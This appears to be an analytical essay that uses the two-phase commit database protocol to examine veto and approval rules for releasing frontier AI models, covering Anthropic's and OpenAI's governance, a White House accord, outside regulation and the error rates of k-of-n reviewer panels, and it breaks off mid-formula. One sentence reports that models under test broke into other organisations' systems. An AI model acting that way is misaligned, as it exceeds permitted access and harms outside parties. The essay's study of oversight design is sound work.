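# Unanimous approval with a single veto: two-phase commit as a model for decisions to release frontier AI

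## How two-phase commit works, and how it maps onto approving a model release

Two-phase commit is a fixed sequence of messages that database systems use when a single change affects data on several machines. In the first phase, one machine collects a yes or no from every machine involved. In the second, it announces the result. The change takes effect on every machine if all the answers were yes, and on none if any answer was no. Lechtenbörger (2018), in *Two-Phase Commit Protocol*, defines it as a way for servers to reach and enforce a unanimous decision. The protocol is old and very widely used. Abadi (2019), who argues for abandoning it in *It’s Time to Move on from Two Phase Commit*, lists Oracle, PostgreSQL, MariaDB and Cloud Spanner among the systems that run it.

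A decision to release a powerful AI model can take the same outward form. Several people or bodies examine the model, and under a unanimity rule the release goes ahead only if all of them approve, so any one of them can veto it by voting no. The votes are counted as they are in a database, but whether the rule serves the same purpose depends on what kind of votes they are, and database votes are rather unusual.

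### A transfer between two banks

A transaction is a group of operations that must take effect together or not at all. Suppose Anna has £500 at one bank, Ben has £100 at another, and the banks have linked their databases so that one transaction can span both. If Anna sends Ben £200, the transfer requires a debit on her bank's machine and a credit on his bank's.

If the debit takes effect and the second machine crashes before the credit, the accounts hold £300 and £100, and £200 has vanished. If only the credit takes effect, the total rises from £600 to £800. Krzyzanowski (2021), in *Distributed Transactions*, also uses a transfer to show that the total across all accounts must be the same before and after. A transfer that fails completely leaves the £600 where it was, and the customer can try again. A half-finished transfer is worse, partly because neither database contains anything that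 looks wrong. A £200 debit is an ordinary entry, so the error shows only when the two databases are compared.

Two-phase commit checks whether both banks can carry out their parts of the transaction before either does so. Otherwise, one machine might reject its instruction after the other has carried it out. The database processes at the two banks are the participants. Each holds part of the transaction and votes on whether it can carry that part out. Another process, the coordinator, requests the votes, counts them and sends out the decision. All of these processes are programs, and a "vote" is a one-word message.

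By the time the protocol starts, the banks have done the work provisionally. Each has computed its new balance, keeps it hidden from other users and has locked the account. Abdallah, Guerraoui and Pucheral (2002), in *Dictatorial Transaction Processing*, and the textbook chapter by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), *Distributed Recovery*, give essentially the same sequence from there:

1. The coordinator sends every participant a request to prepare.
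2. Each participant checks whether it can make its own change permanent, even if it loses power a moment later.
3. A participant that passes the check writes the change and a record of its yes to durable storage (a disk, or anything else that survives a crash), and only then sends the yes. A participant that fails the check cancels its part and sends a no.
4. The coordinator counts the votes.
5. If every participant voted yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to its own durable storage and sends that decision out. Otherwise it writes "abort" and tells the participants that voted yes.
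6. Each participant writes down the decision, carries it out, unlocks the account and sends an acknowledgement, after which the coordinator can discard its notes on the transaction.

In step 3, a bank must record its yes vote before sending it, so that the vote remains binding after a restart. Suppose Ben's bank sent its yes first and crashed before writing anything down. After the restart, its log would show no vote, so the program would treat the transaction as still open to cancellation and cancel it. Meanwhile the coordinator, having received yes votes from both banks, would have told Anna's bank to go ahead.

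In the successful case, both banks vote yes. The program at Anna's bank finds enough money to cover the debit, writes the new balance of £300 and its yes vote to disk, and sends the vote. Ben's bank does the same with its own new balance, also £300. The transfer has happened once the coordinator writes "commit", even though neither bank has received the message yet. According to Abdallah and colleagues, a transaction with n participants requires 4n messages and 2n + 1 forced writes, which are writes that must reach the disk before the protocol can continue. With two participants, this transfer therefore takes eight messages and five forced writes.

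If the disk at Ben's bank is full, the same transfer fails. Anna's bank votes yes as before and can then no longer cancel on its own, so the £200 stays on hold. Ben's bank has no room to store the new balance, so it cancels its part and votes no. The coordinator writes "abort" and informs Anna's bank, which restores her balance to £500. Ben's bank needs no message because it has already cancelled. A single no would also have stopped the transfer if there had been two hundred participants. The only loss is a little time, since Anna can try again once somebody clears the disk, and the second attempt may well succeed.

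A missing vote has the same effect as a no, because the coordinator waits only for a set time and then aborts. A coordinator crash is a worse problem if it happens after participants have voted yes but before they learn the decision, since they may then be unable to commit or abort.

### The formal requirements

Theorists call the protocol's task the atomic commitment problem, and Abdallah and colleagues specify it with four properties, including agreement, integrity and termination. Agreement, the all-or-nothing property, means that no two participants reach different decisions. Integrity means that no participant reverses a decision. Termination means that once engineers have repaired every failure, and if no new one occurs, every participant eventually reaches a decision.

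The remaining property, validity, contains the voting rule. Participants can commit only if all of them vote yes, and they must commit if all vote yes and nothing fails.

The first half of the rule gives each participant what Abdallah and colleagues call a veto right. The second half is needed because, as Bernstein and colleagues explain, a protocol that aborted every transaction would satisfy all the other requirements and be useless. They deliberately allow one exception, which is that if something fails along the way, the decision may be abort even though every vote was yes. University of Washington lecture notes describe an unnecessary abort as logically fine but wasteful. The designers made no similar allowance for an unnecessary commit, because a wrong commit corrupts data, whereas a needless abort means redoing some work.

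Participants have a veto because a machine that has just broken can't do its share of the transaction. The veto wasn't designed to catch bad transactions. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, considers it desirable that any participant can abort on its own before the commit, and describes two-phase commit as a way to minimize the period when it can't. Abdallah and colleagues show that databases can do without the veto if the coordinator makes sure beforehand that no participant could have a reason to vote no.

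### What a yes and a no mean

A yes vote in two-phase commit reports that the participant has carried out its share of the work successfully. It also binds the participant to make that share permanent if the decision is commit, even after a crash. Between sending the yes vote and receiving the decision, the participant can neither commit nor abort on its own, and Abdallah and colleagues call this the uncertainty period.

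A participant votes no because of a local fault, such as a change that would break a rule about the data (a balance below zero, say), a conflict with a concurrent transaction, a memory fault or a storage problem. The protocol does not require the participant to give the reason. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, a participant "may vote No for any reason". In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) also let a participant that has not yet prepared abort spontaneously, and their formal model includes no cause for the abort.

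Each database votes on whether it can carry out its part of the transaction, not on whether the transaction is wise. If Anna is sending her savings to a swindler, both databases correctly vote yes, because the money is in the account and the disks work. A bank may have programmed a rule against suspicious payments, but then people made that judgement when they wrote the rule, and the database only checks whether the rule blocks this payment.

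Gray traces two-phase commit back to contract law and compares it to a wedding. The minister asks each partner for consent, each gives up the right to back out by saying "I do", and the minister pronounces them married. The comparison is a good one because each partner is the authority on their own consent. But in Gray's telling, the minister first asks whether anyone present objects. A guest who objects promises nothing and makes a claim, which may be false, about whether the marriage should take place. A person who reviews an AI model before its release is usually in the guest's position.

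### Crashes but no lies

Bernstein and colleagues state that the protocol's correctness depends on every site being fail-stop, which means that it either works correctly or doesn't work at all, and "never performs incorrect actions". They concede that this is an idealisation, because bugs do make computers act wrongly. Gray and Lamport assume much the same, and add that a failed process does not forget its state. Under these assumptions, processes follow their algorithm and may crash, but they never send a false vote, and each has an accurate record of its own state.

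Suppose the middle assumption fails because a bug makes Ben's bank vote yes although its disk is full. The coordinator counts two yes votes and commits. Anna's bank pays out £200, but Ben's bank cannot record it. No step of the protocol catches the error, because Anna's bank has no data about the disk at Ben's bank, and neither would a hundred more participants. Requiring every participant to vote yes protects the transaction when the faulty participant reports its fault, but not when that participant wrongly votes yes.

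Two-phase commit assumes that components do not send false or contradictory messages. Computer scientists study this kind of failure under the name Byzantine fault tolerance. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) compares unreliable or malicious AI components to machines that fail in this way, and proposes an architecture based on consensus among the AI components.

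Databases, like human reviewers, can reach different decisions on the same case. Abadi points out that the same transaction, run on the same initial data, may commit at 2:00 and abort at 3:00 because a machine failed or two transactions blocked each other. In Abadi's analysis, this unpredictability is the main reason the protocol is so complicated. If only the data could cause an abort, each machine could work out the result from the data, and they would not need a vote at the end.

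The protocol has a narrower requirement, that each vote truthfully report a process's local state at the time of the vote. The process need not be deterministic in other respects. The no vote at 3:00 is true because there was a blockage at 3:00. By contrast, a reviewer might reject a model on Tuesday but have approved it on Thursday, on the same evidence and by the same standard. The model has not changed, so the two verdicts cannot both be right.

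### Frontier models, releases and reviewers

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. Because which models qualify changes as models improve, lawmakers have defined the term by the amount of computation used in training. EU law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary steps of arithmetic, and the laws of California and New York set it at 10^26.

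Releasing a model means making it available outside the developer. A developer can run the model on its own computers and offer access as a service, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. In a database, most actions can be undone if the transaction aborts, but some cannot, such as a cash dispenser handing out notes. Gray calls these real actions, and the system has to hold them back until the transaction commits. Publishing weights is a real action in Gray's sense, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded. Offering a service is only partly reversible, because the developer can switch it off but cannot undo what people have already done with it.

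A release review comes before this step. It usually tests what the model can do in dangerous fields and how well its safeguards hold up, and it ends with somebody deciding whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's version, in which senior leadership reads the report on the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Someone outside the company could also make the decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes release gate regulation, under which regulators could in time decide whether to authorise potentially high-risk models, based on independent tests.

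A reviewer is any person, body or AI system asked to approve a release, such as a company's security chief, an outside auditor, a government institute or a second AI model that reads the test results.

### Part by part

Nobody appears to have proposed two-phase commit as a model for release decisions, so the comparison has to be judged on its own merits. The closest published work applies ideas from databases to a narrower problem, controlling AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a check that blocks an irreversible action, such as merging new code into a project, unless a ledger holds a valid approval of exactly that version of the code. They leave approval by several parties out of scope. *Cordon* (2026) has a prepare step that holds back an agent's external effects until they pass validation.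 In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them.

The closest work on voting is *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), which sets out a formal rule for changes that AI agents propose to infrastructure. Some evaluators can veto a change. A change is approved if none of them vetoes it, fewer than a set number of evaluators reject it, and at least a set number approve it. A change that meets the conditions for neither approval nor rejection is escalated. This rule, too, covers changes that a system makes while it runs, not the decision to release the system.

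The table sets each part of two-phase commit beside its counterpart in a release decision.

| Part of the protocol | Counterpart in a release decision | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Release of one version of a model, together with its safeguards | Mostly |
| Coordinator | The office that collects the approvals, at the developer or a regulator | **Doubtful**: it may have a stake in the result |
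| Participant | Reviewer | **Doubtful**: most reviewers carry out no part of the release |
| Request to prepare | Submission of the model and the test results | Yes, if the version stays fixed |
| Local check | Running tests and interpreting them | **Doubtful**: the question is about the model, not about the reviewer's own state |
| Yes vote | Approval | **Doubtful**: an opinion, often with no promise to do anything |
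| No vote | Refusal | **Doubtful**: a verdict on the release, not a report of a local fault |
| Record in durable storage | Signed approval of a named version | Yes |
| Count | Every reviewer must approve | Yes |
| Time limit, with silence as a no | Deadline for the review | **Doubtful**: silence may only mean that the reviewer is busy |
| Commit | Release | Yes for weights, partly for a service |
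| Abort | The model stays unreleased | **Doubtful**: waiting has costs, and a second attempt may meet the same no |
| Acknowledgement | Confirmation that safeguards and monitoring are running | Loosely |

The record-keeping and the arithmetic of two-phase commit apply to model releases almost unchanged, and the record-keeping is worth copying even if one rejects the rest of the comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that a log entry recording that Alice approved does not identify what she approved. A developer that adjusts a model after the reviewers have signed off has the same problem, because they approved a different version from the one being released.

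Taken literally, the second half of validity would oblige a developer to release any model that all the reviewers had approved, which no developer would accept and no regulator has reason to want. The textbook protocol already solves this problem, because in the version that Bernstein and colleagues describe, the coordinator also votes. A developer that collects the approvals can therefore count as one more voter with a veto.

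Restricting everyone to yes or no fits AI release less well, because reviewers often object to something the developer could fix. A database has little use for a conditional yes, since negotiation can't fix a problem such as a full disk. Proposed designs for reviewing AI often add a third answer. The reviewers in *Guarded Commits* can edit the work before it goes through, and the regulators in the release gate proposal could demand more tests or further safeguards. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes bodies that could approve, require modifications to, or veto how others deploy AI research.

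A release review can also run for weeks across several organisations, whereas Gray was thinking of transactions that last a second or two. Gray showed the limits of the transaction concept with the example of a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel with separate companies, perhaps over several days. Each company treats its booking as final, so calling off the trip requires a further round of cancellations rather than a simple abort. Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles" under this example, and ended the paper by wondering whether "every good idea is generalized to its level of inapplicability". Gray was still optimistic that the concept could be extended to such cases with some repairs. A weeks-long release review is much more like the travel agent's bookings than Anna's transfer.

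The most serious problem, though, is in the rows about the participant, its check and its vote. A database participant votes on its own part of the work, and no other participant has the information to cast that vote. Reviewers all vote on the same model, which is not part of any reviewer's own work. Others can examine it too, and any reviewer can be wrong about it.

In other release votes, a team reports on its own work and commits to keeping it that way. For example, the developer can ask the security team whether the weights are on protected servers, and the operations team whether the monitoring is switched on. In *Introduction*, a text for Microsoft's transaction software, Gray gives the similar example of a film director who calls "Ready on the set?" before "Action!" A single no should stop the release here, as it would stop a bank transfer, because releasing a model without its monitoring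 would complete only part of the transaction.

The same meeting may then use the same rule to decide whether the model would give too much help to somebody building a biological weapon. The minutes would record both votes as unanimous, even though the people in the room could answer the first question by checking their own work, while the second required them to interpret evidence about how the model will behave when strangers use it.

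## Who can stop a frontier model release today

At the largest American developers, one or two senior executives usually decide whether to release a frontier model. Many other people examine it first, but most of them can only advise, and only a few can overturn the executives' decision. The companies wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

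### Anthropic: two approvals, and sometimes four

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on the Risk Report, in which the company describes what its models can do, what safeguards it has in place and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any deployment plans that depend on it.

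Taken literally, the policy gives the chief executive and the officer a veto each, but it has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer is also a member of staff and may find it hard to refuse the chief executive, a pressure that doesn't exist when a database process votes against a commit.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a release decision afterwards. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. The board could still intervene, since it can dismiss the chief executive, but a release can go ahead without the board's approval.

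There is one exception, which involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. Suppose Anthropic concludes that a new model would give dangerous help to somebody building a weapon, but that a competitor's model already gives the same help. The total danger is high, but Anthropic's release would add little to it. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives. Any of the four can then block it.

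Requiring more approvals here makes sense because "others are doing it anyway" is a convenient argument for a company that wants to sell something, though it may also be true. But the extra approvals depend on the kind of argument, not on how dangerous the model is. If the executives judge a very capable model safe in absolute terms, neither the board nor the trust has to approve the release, even if the executives are wrong.

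The rule is also weaker than the number of approvals suggests. In a database, each vote concerns one transaction, but the four parties approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers all the models public at the time and some that only staff use. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed, but the approval procedure is written for Risk Reports, so it is unclear how the four-party rule applies to a model released between two reports.

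Someone also has to decide whether marginal risk played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose decision would need further approval may also decide whether it needs that approval. The board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so the trust could in principle lose its veto without having a vote on the change. Its power to appoint directors gives it some protection.

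External reviewers have no vote. Anthropic must commission at least one external review when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained both powers in April, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

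The reviewers receive a nearly complete report and comment on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the review must not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. They must keep confidential information to themselves but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

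External review comes too late to work as a vote. If the executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the trust that day, the reviewers may receive it as late as 8 March, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, by 7 April. By then the executives have made their decision, and many of the models in the report are already public. Anthropic wants to move towards having external reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and says it may require this later. Even then, a reviewer who thought a model should not have been released could only say so in public.

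Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Public criticism can be meaningful if employees, customers or legislators act on it, but it gives the critic no control over the release.

Anthropic has also promised to delay in two situations, regardless of who supports going ahead. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Outside these cases it "would strongly consider" pausing, which is not a commitment. The conditions reflect Anthropic's worry about one developer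 stopping while others continue. The promises resemble a database rule that forbids a negative balance, except that Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is clear or strong enough for them to apply.

### OpenAI: one decider and a board committee

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, bars the company from deploying a model without further safeguards if the risk left after existing safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. The rule's effect depends on who judges what is acceptable, and for that OpenAI refers readers to an older document.

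OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025, assigns an internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, to recommend safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the recommendations and makes the final decision. That person could approve a release even if every member of the group opposed it.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved the committee's power to halt releases, even those that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets the board reverse leadership's decisions.

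This is a real veto, but unlike in two-phase commit, silence doesn't block the release. OpenAI's leadership can release a model without the committee's approval, so the release goes ahead unless the committee notices a problem and decides to act on it. This makes it less likely that a safe model is held up because somebody is away, but it also raises the risk that a dangerous one is released because nobody looked closely.

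OpenAI Ireland Limited, which legally provides OpenAI's most capable models in Europe, has its own board, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Oversight need not include a vote on each release, and OpenAI's framework does not describe one.

These arrangements are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, at which the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework.

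In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires one review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models under test broke into other organisations' systems, and a vote on release would have come too late to prevent those break-ins.

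OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI.

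If a model must pass two reviews but the same leadership makes both decisions, only one person or group has a veto, which they can use twice. The additional review gives them better information and an earlier chance to stop, but it doesn't protect against their bad judgement as a second, independent decider might. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI brought in four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, but assessing a model is different from approving its release.

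### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers were vaguer in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability to go on general release only after an appropriate governance body within the company finds the safety case adequate, but it doesn't specify which body. The previous edition, from February 2025, gave three examples of councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. It joined them with "and/or", which leaves unclear whether each council has a veto or the company needs only one of them to agree.

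Meta's February 2025 framework had researchers inside and outside the company assess risks and senior decision-makers review their assessments. Management appears to make a single decision, with advice from experts. xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as weapons or loss of control. These owners might be able to veto a release because of their hazard, or they might only be responsible for reducing it.

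*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment from December 2025, found that company frameworks generally leave final decision rights and veto rights unclear. Suppose the head of biosecurity at a developer writes "I do not approve" on the day before a launch. If the rules don't make clear whether that is a vote or a comment, the people who want to launch, who are also under time pressure, will be tempted to treat it as a comment. In two-phase commit, by contrast, the database coordinator has a list of the participants before it collects any votes.

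### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text with four layers of checks. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

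The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. It also came without dates, which the companies supplied in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do the following:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
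| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

The deadline for the auditor covers only hiring one. The auditor has no deadline to finish, so a release can't depend on the result. None of the four layers gives the auditor the power to block a release either. An auditor who finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure it gets fixed, but the company could release its next model before then.

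The auditor also has a different task from deciding whether a model is safe to release. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with auditors on whether their systems work as the designers intended. A company could pass that audit and still release a model that is too dangerous if its controls worked as designed but the design was too weak.

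Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so a company that dislikes strict auditors can look for a lenient one. This would matter much more if the auditor had a veto, because a company's choice of auditor would then largely determine whether its model was released.

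The board committee is the more promising part of the accord for establishing a veto, because directors, unlike auditors, can instruct a chief executive. OpenAI's committee, for example, has the power to halt a release. But the accord makes the committee responsible only for overseeing controls, so each company would have to grant it the power to stop a launch.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. Such a board could be anything from a discussion group to a licensing authority.

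### Approval from outside the company

Two large jurisdictions already give a public authority some power over releases. In China, a company must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public. Much of that process concerns political content in the service's output, and it is not a general test for catastrophic risk. In the European Union, a developer does not need permission to release a frontier model, but the European Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. Such a request is of little use once the developer has published the weights. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request.

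Several American proposals would add an outside judgement before release. They include proposals from the think tank Third Way and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as the release gate proposal from the previous section.

Anthropic itself recommends something close to this. It would like third parties to decide which developers must formally argue that their systems are safe, and whether each argument is adequate. It recommends this because developers face a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on all of them and one company that holds itself to a high standard can't make the others do so. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards, so that developers don't gravitate to the laxest. One argument could cover a category of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new approval for every release.

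The main bill to test this idea in Congress has been the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 so that the government could gather evidence on dangers such as loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and those that deployed a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill did not require models to pass the tests, so a developer could still release one after alarming results. The government would have no power to veto a release unless Congress later added it.

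In a statement of its policy goals, OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. It also backs two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. It wants to develop industry standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support, and the signatories of the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. An industry body of this kind sets standards but leaves each company to decide whether to release its own models. Companies would have to follow the standards only if a law, an insurer or a large customer required it.

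The main argument for requiring outside approval is about incentives. The company that releases a model collects the revenue, while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong, so the company's threshold for "safe enough" is likely to be too low even if everybody there is honest. Applying the requirement to all developers also keeps careful companies from losing business to less careful ones, at least within one country.

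There are serious arguments against giving officials the power to stop a release. They may know less about the models than the people who built them, and may review them slowly. An authority that can stop a release on grounds of safety can also stop one because it dislikes the company or the model's political answers, and the Chinese example shows that this worry is realistic. A large company can withstand a long approval process more easily than a small one, so an approval requirement may protect the firms it is meant to restrain. A national requirement also does not stop weights from being published abroad. The current administration objects to regulation more generally. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the administration's June executive order on advanced AI aimed to promote innovation and reduce burdensome rules.

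Of these, the objection about expertise seems the weakest, since the government could hire or consult the outside testers that developers already give access to. The objection about political abuse is much harder to answer, because it applies even to a competent regulator. It counts more against giving one official an unlimited veto than against a narrow power to refuse on published grounds, with a right of appeal. Concern about small companies is also a reason for narrow coverage, and Anthropic suggests sparing small developers unnecessary burdens.

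### How many unanimity rules are there?

The table sorts the arrangements by the power they give. Joint approval means that more than one party must approve a release or the report that supports it. A power of reversal lets one party overturn another's decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What others can do | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust learn of the decision afterwards | Joint approval by two, with no rule for disagreement |
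| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The same two, plus the board and the trust | External reviewers comment | **Joint approval by four** |
| Chinese registration | Developer and authorities | – | Joint approval by two |
| Release gate (proposed) | Developer and regulator | Independent testers supply evidence | Joint approval by two |
| Third-party judgement of safety arguments (Anthropic's proposal) | Developer and third party | – | Joint approval by two or more |
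| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | Board committee can delay or halt; board can reverse | One decider, with a power of reversal |
| EU law | Developer | Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal | One decider, with a power of reversal |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Group recommends | Advice only |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic | Reviewers publish criticism | Advice only |
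| White House accord | Each company | Auditor reports to a board committee | Advice only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Developer, after compulsory testing | Government tests and reports | Advice only, once the developer has taken part |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (2025 frameworks) | Governance bodies or senior managers | Experts and risk owners contribute | Unclear |

None of these is a true unanimity rule. Anthropic's four-party rule comes closest, but it applies to a periodic report, covers only one kind of argument and gives the external reviewers no vote. Government approval requirements do make two parties agree, since no authority forces a developer to release a model it would rather keep. But the government is the only outside voter, so these requirements are closer to an ordinary licence than to a panel.

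## What requiring every yes does to errors

Requiring every yes suits a database because the votes are truthful, so the rule doesn't have to trade wrong approvals against wrong refusals. Committing on four yes votes out of five would only do harm, because whenever one disk was full, four databases would make the change and the fifth would not. Requiring all five doesn't stop sound transactions either, since every participant votes yes to them unless something fails.

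A false approval is a decision to release an AI model that is not safe enough, and a false refusal is a decision to block one that is. For a given panel of fallible reviewers, requiring more yes votes makes false approvals rarer and false refusals more common.

Both terms assume there is a fact about whether the model is safe enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this kind of assumption the controversial premise in the mathematics of group decisions, but adds that in politics the real problem is often an ambiguous question. Release reviews can have the same problem. If one reviewer asks whether a model is dangerous and another asks whether it is more dangerous than a competitor's, they can reach different answers and both be right.

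### Five reviewers, one question

In a same-question panel, all n reviewers judge whether a model is safe enough overall. Suppose each reviewer refuses a safe model with probability a and approves an unsafe one with probability b, and that their mistakes are independent.

Under unanimity, an unsafe model is released only if all $n$ reviewers wrongly approve it, so the false approval rate is $b^n$. A safe model is released only if none of them wrongly refuses it, which has probability $(1-a)^n$. The false refusal rate is therefore $1-(1-a)^n$. Each additional reviewer lowers the false approval rate and raises the false refusal rate.

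In an invented example with five reviewers, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the panel's false approval rate is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, and its false refusal rate is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single reviewer's rates would be 20% and 10%, so the panel makes false approvals 625 times rarer and false refusals about four times more common.

Unanimity is the strictest of the k-of-n rules, under which a release goes ahead if at least k of the n reviewers approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of model with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve it is

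$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

For unsafe models, p is b, and for safe models, it is 1 − a. Under a three-of-five rule, for example, an unsafe model gets exactly three yes votes 5.1% of the time, four 0.6% of the time and five 0.03% of the time, for a total false approval rate of 5.8%.

The last two columns of the table assume that developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe.

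| Approvals needed | False approval rate | False refusal rate | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 67 | 0.01 |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% | 26 | 0.4 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 73 |
| **5 of 5** | **0.03%** | **41%** | **0.03** | **369** |

Under unanimity, the panel refuses 469 of the 1,000 models, and 369 of those are safe. Most of the refusals are therefore mistakes, and they stand unless somebody rechecks them.

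### When unanimity is worth its refusals

Compared with a three-of-five rule, unanimity prevents 5.76 more unsafe releases per 1,000 submissions but also blocks 361 more safe models, or about 63 for each unsafe release prevented. Unanimity is therefore the better of the two rules only if a false approval does more than about 63 times as much harm as a false refusal.

This figure assumes that one submission in ten is unsafe. Multiplying the loss from each error by the share of submissions in which it could occur allows for other proportions. The weighted loss from false approval must be about 7 times that from false refusal. With nine safe models for every unsafe one, the loss from a single false approval must therefore be about 63 times that from a single false refusal.

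However, three-of-five isn't unanimity's closest rival. Going from four-of-five to unanimity prevents only 0.64 unsafe releases and blocks 295 more safe models, so a false approval would have to be about 461 times as costly as a false refusal. Four-of-five is the best rule for every cost ratio between about 13 and 461. Sah and Stiglitz derive the general condition for unanimity to be the best k-of-n rule, which in the notation used here is

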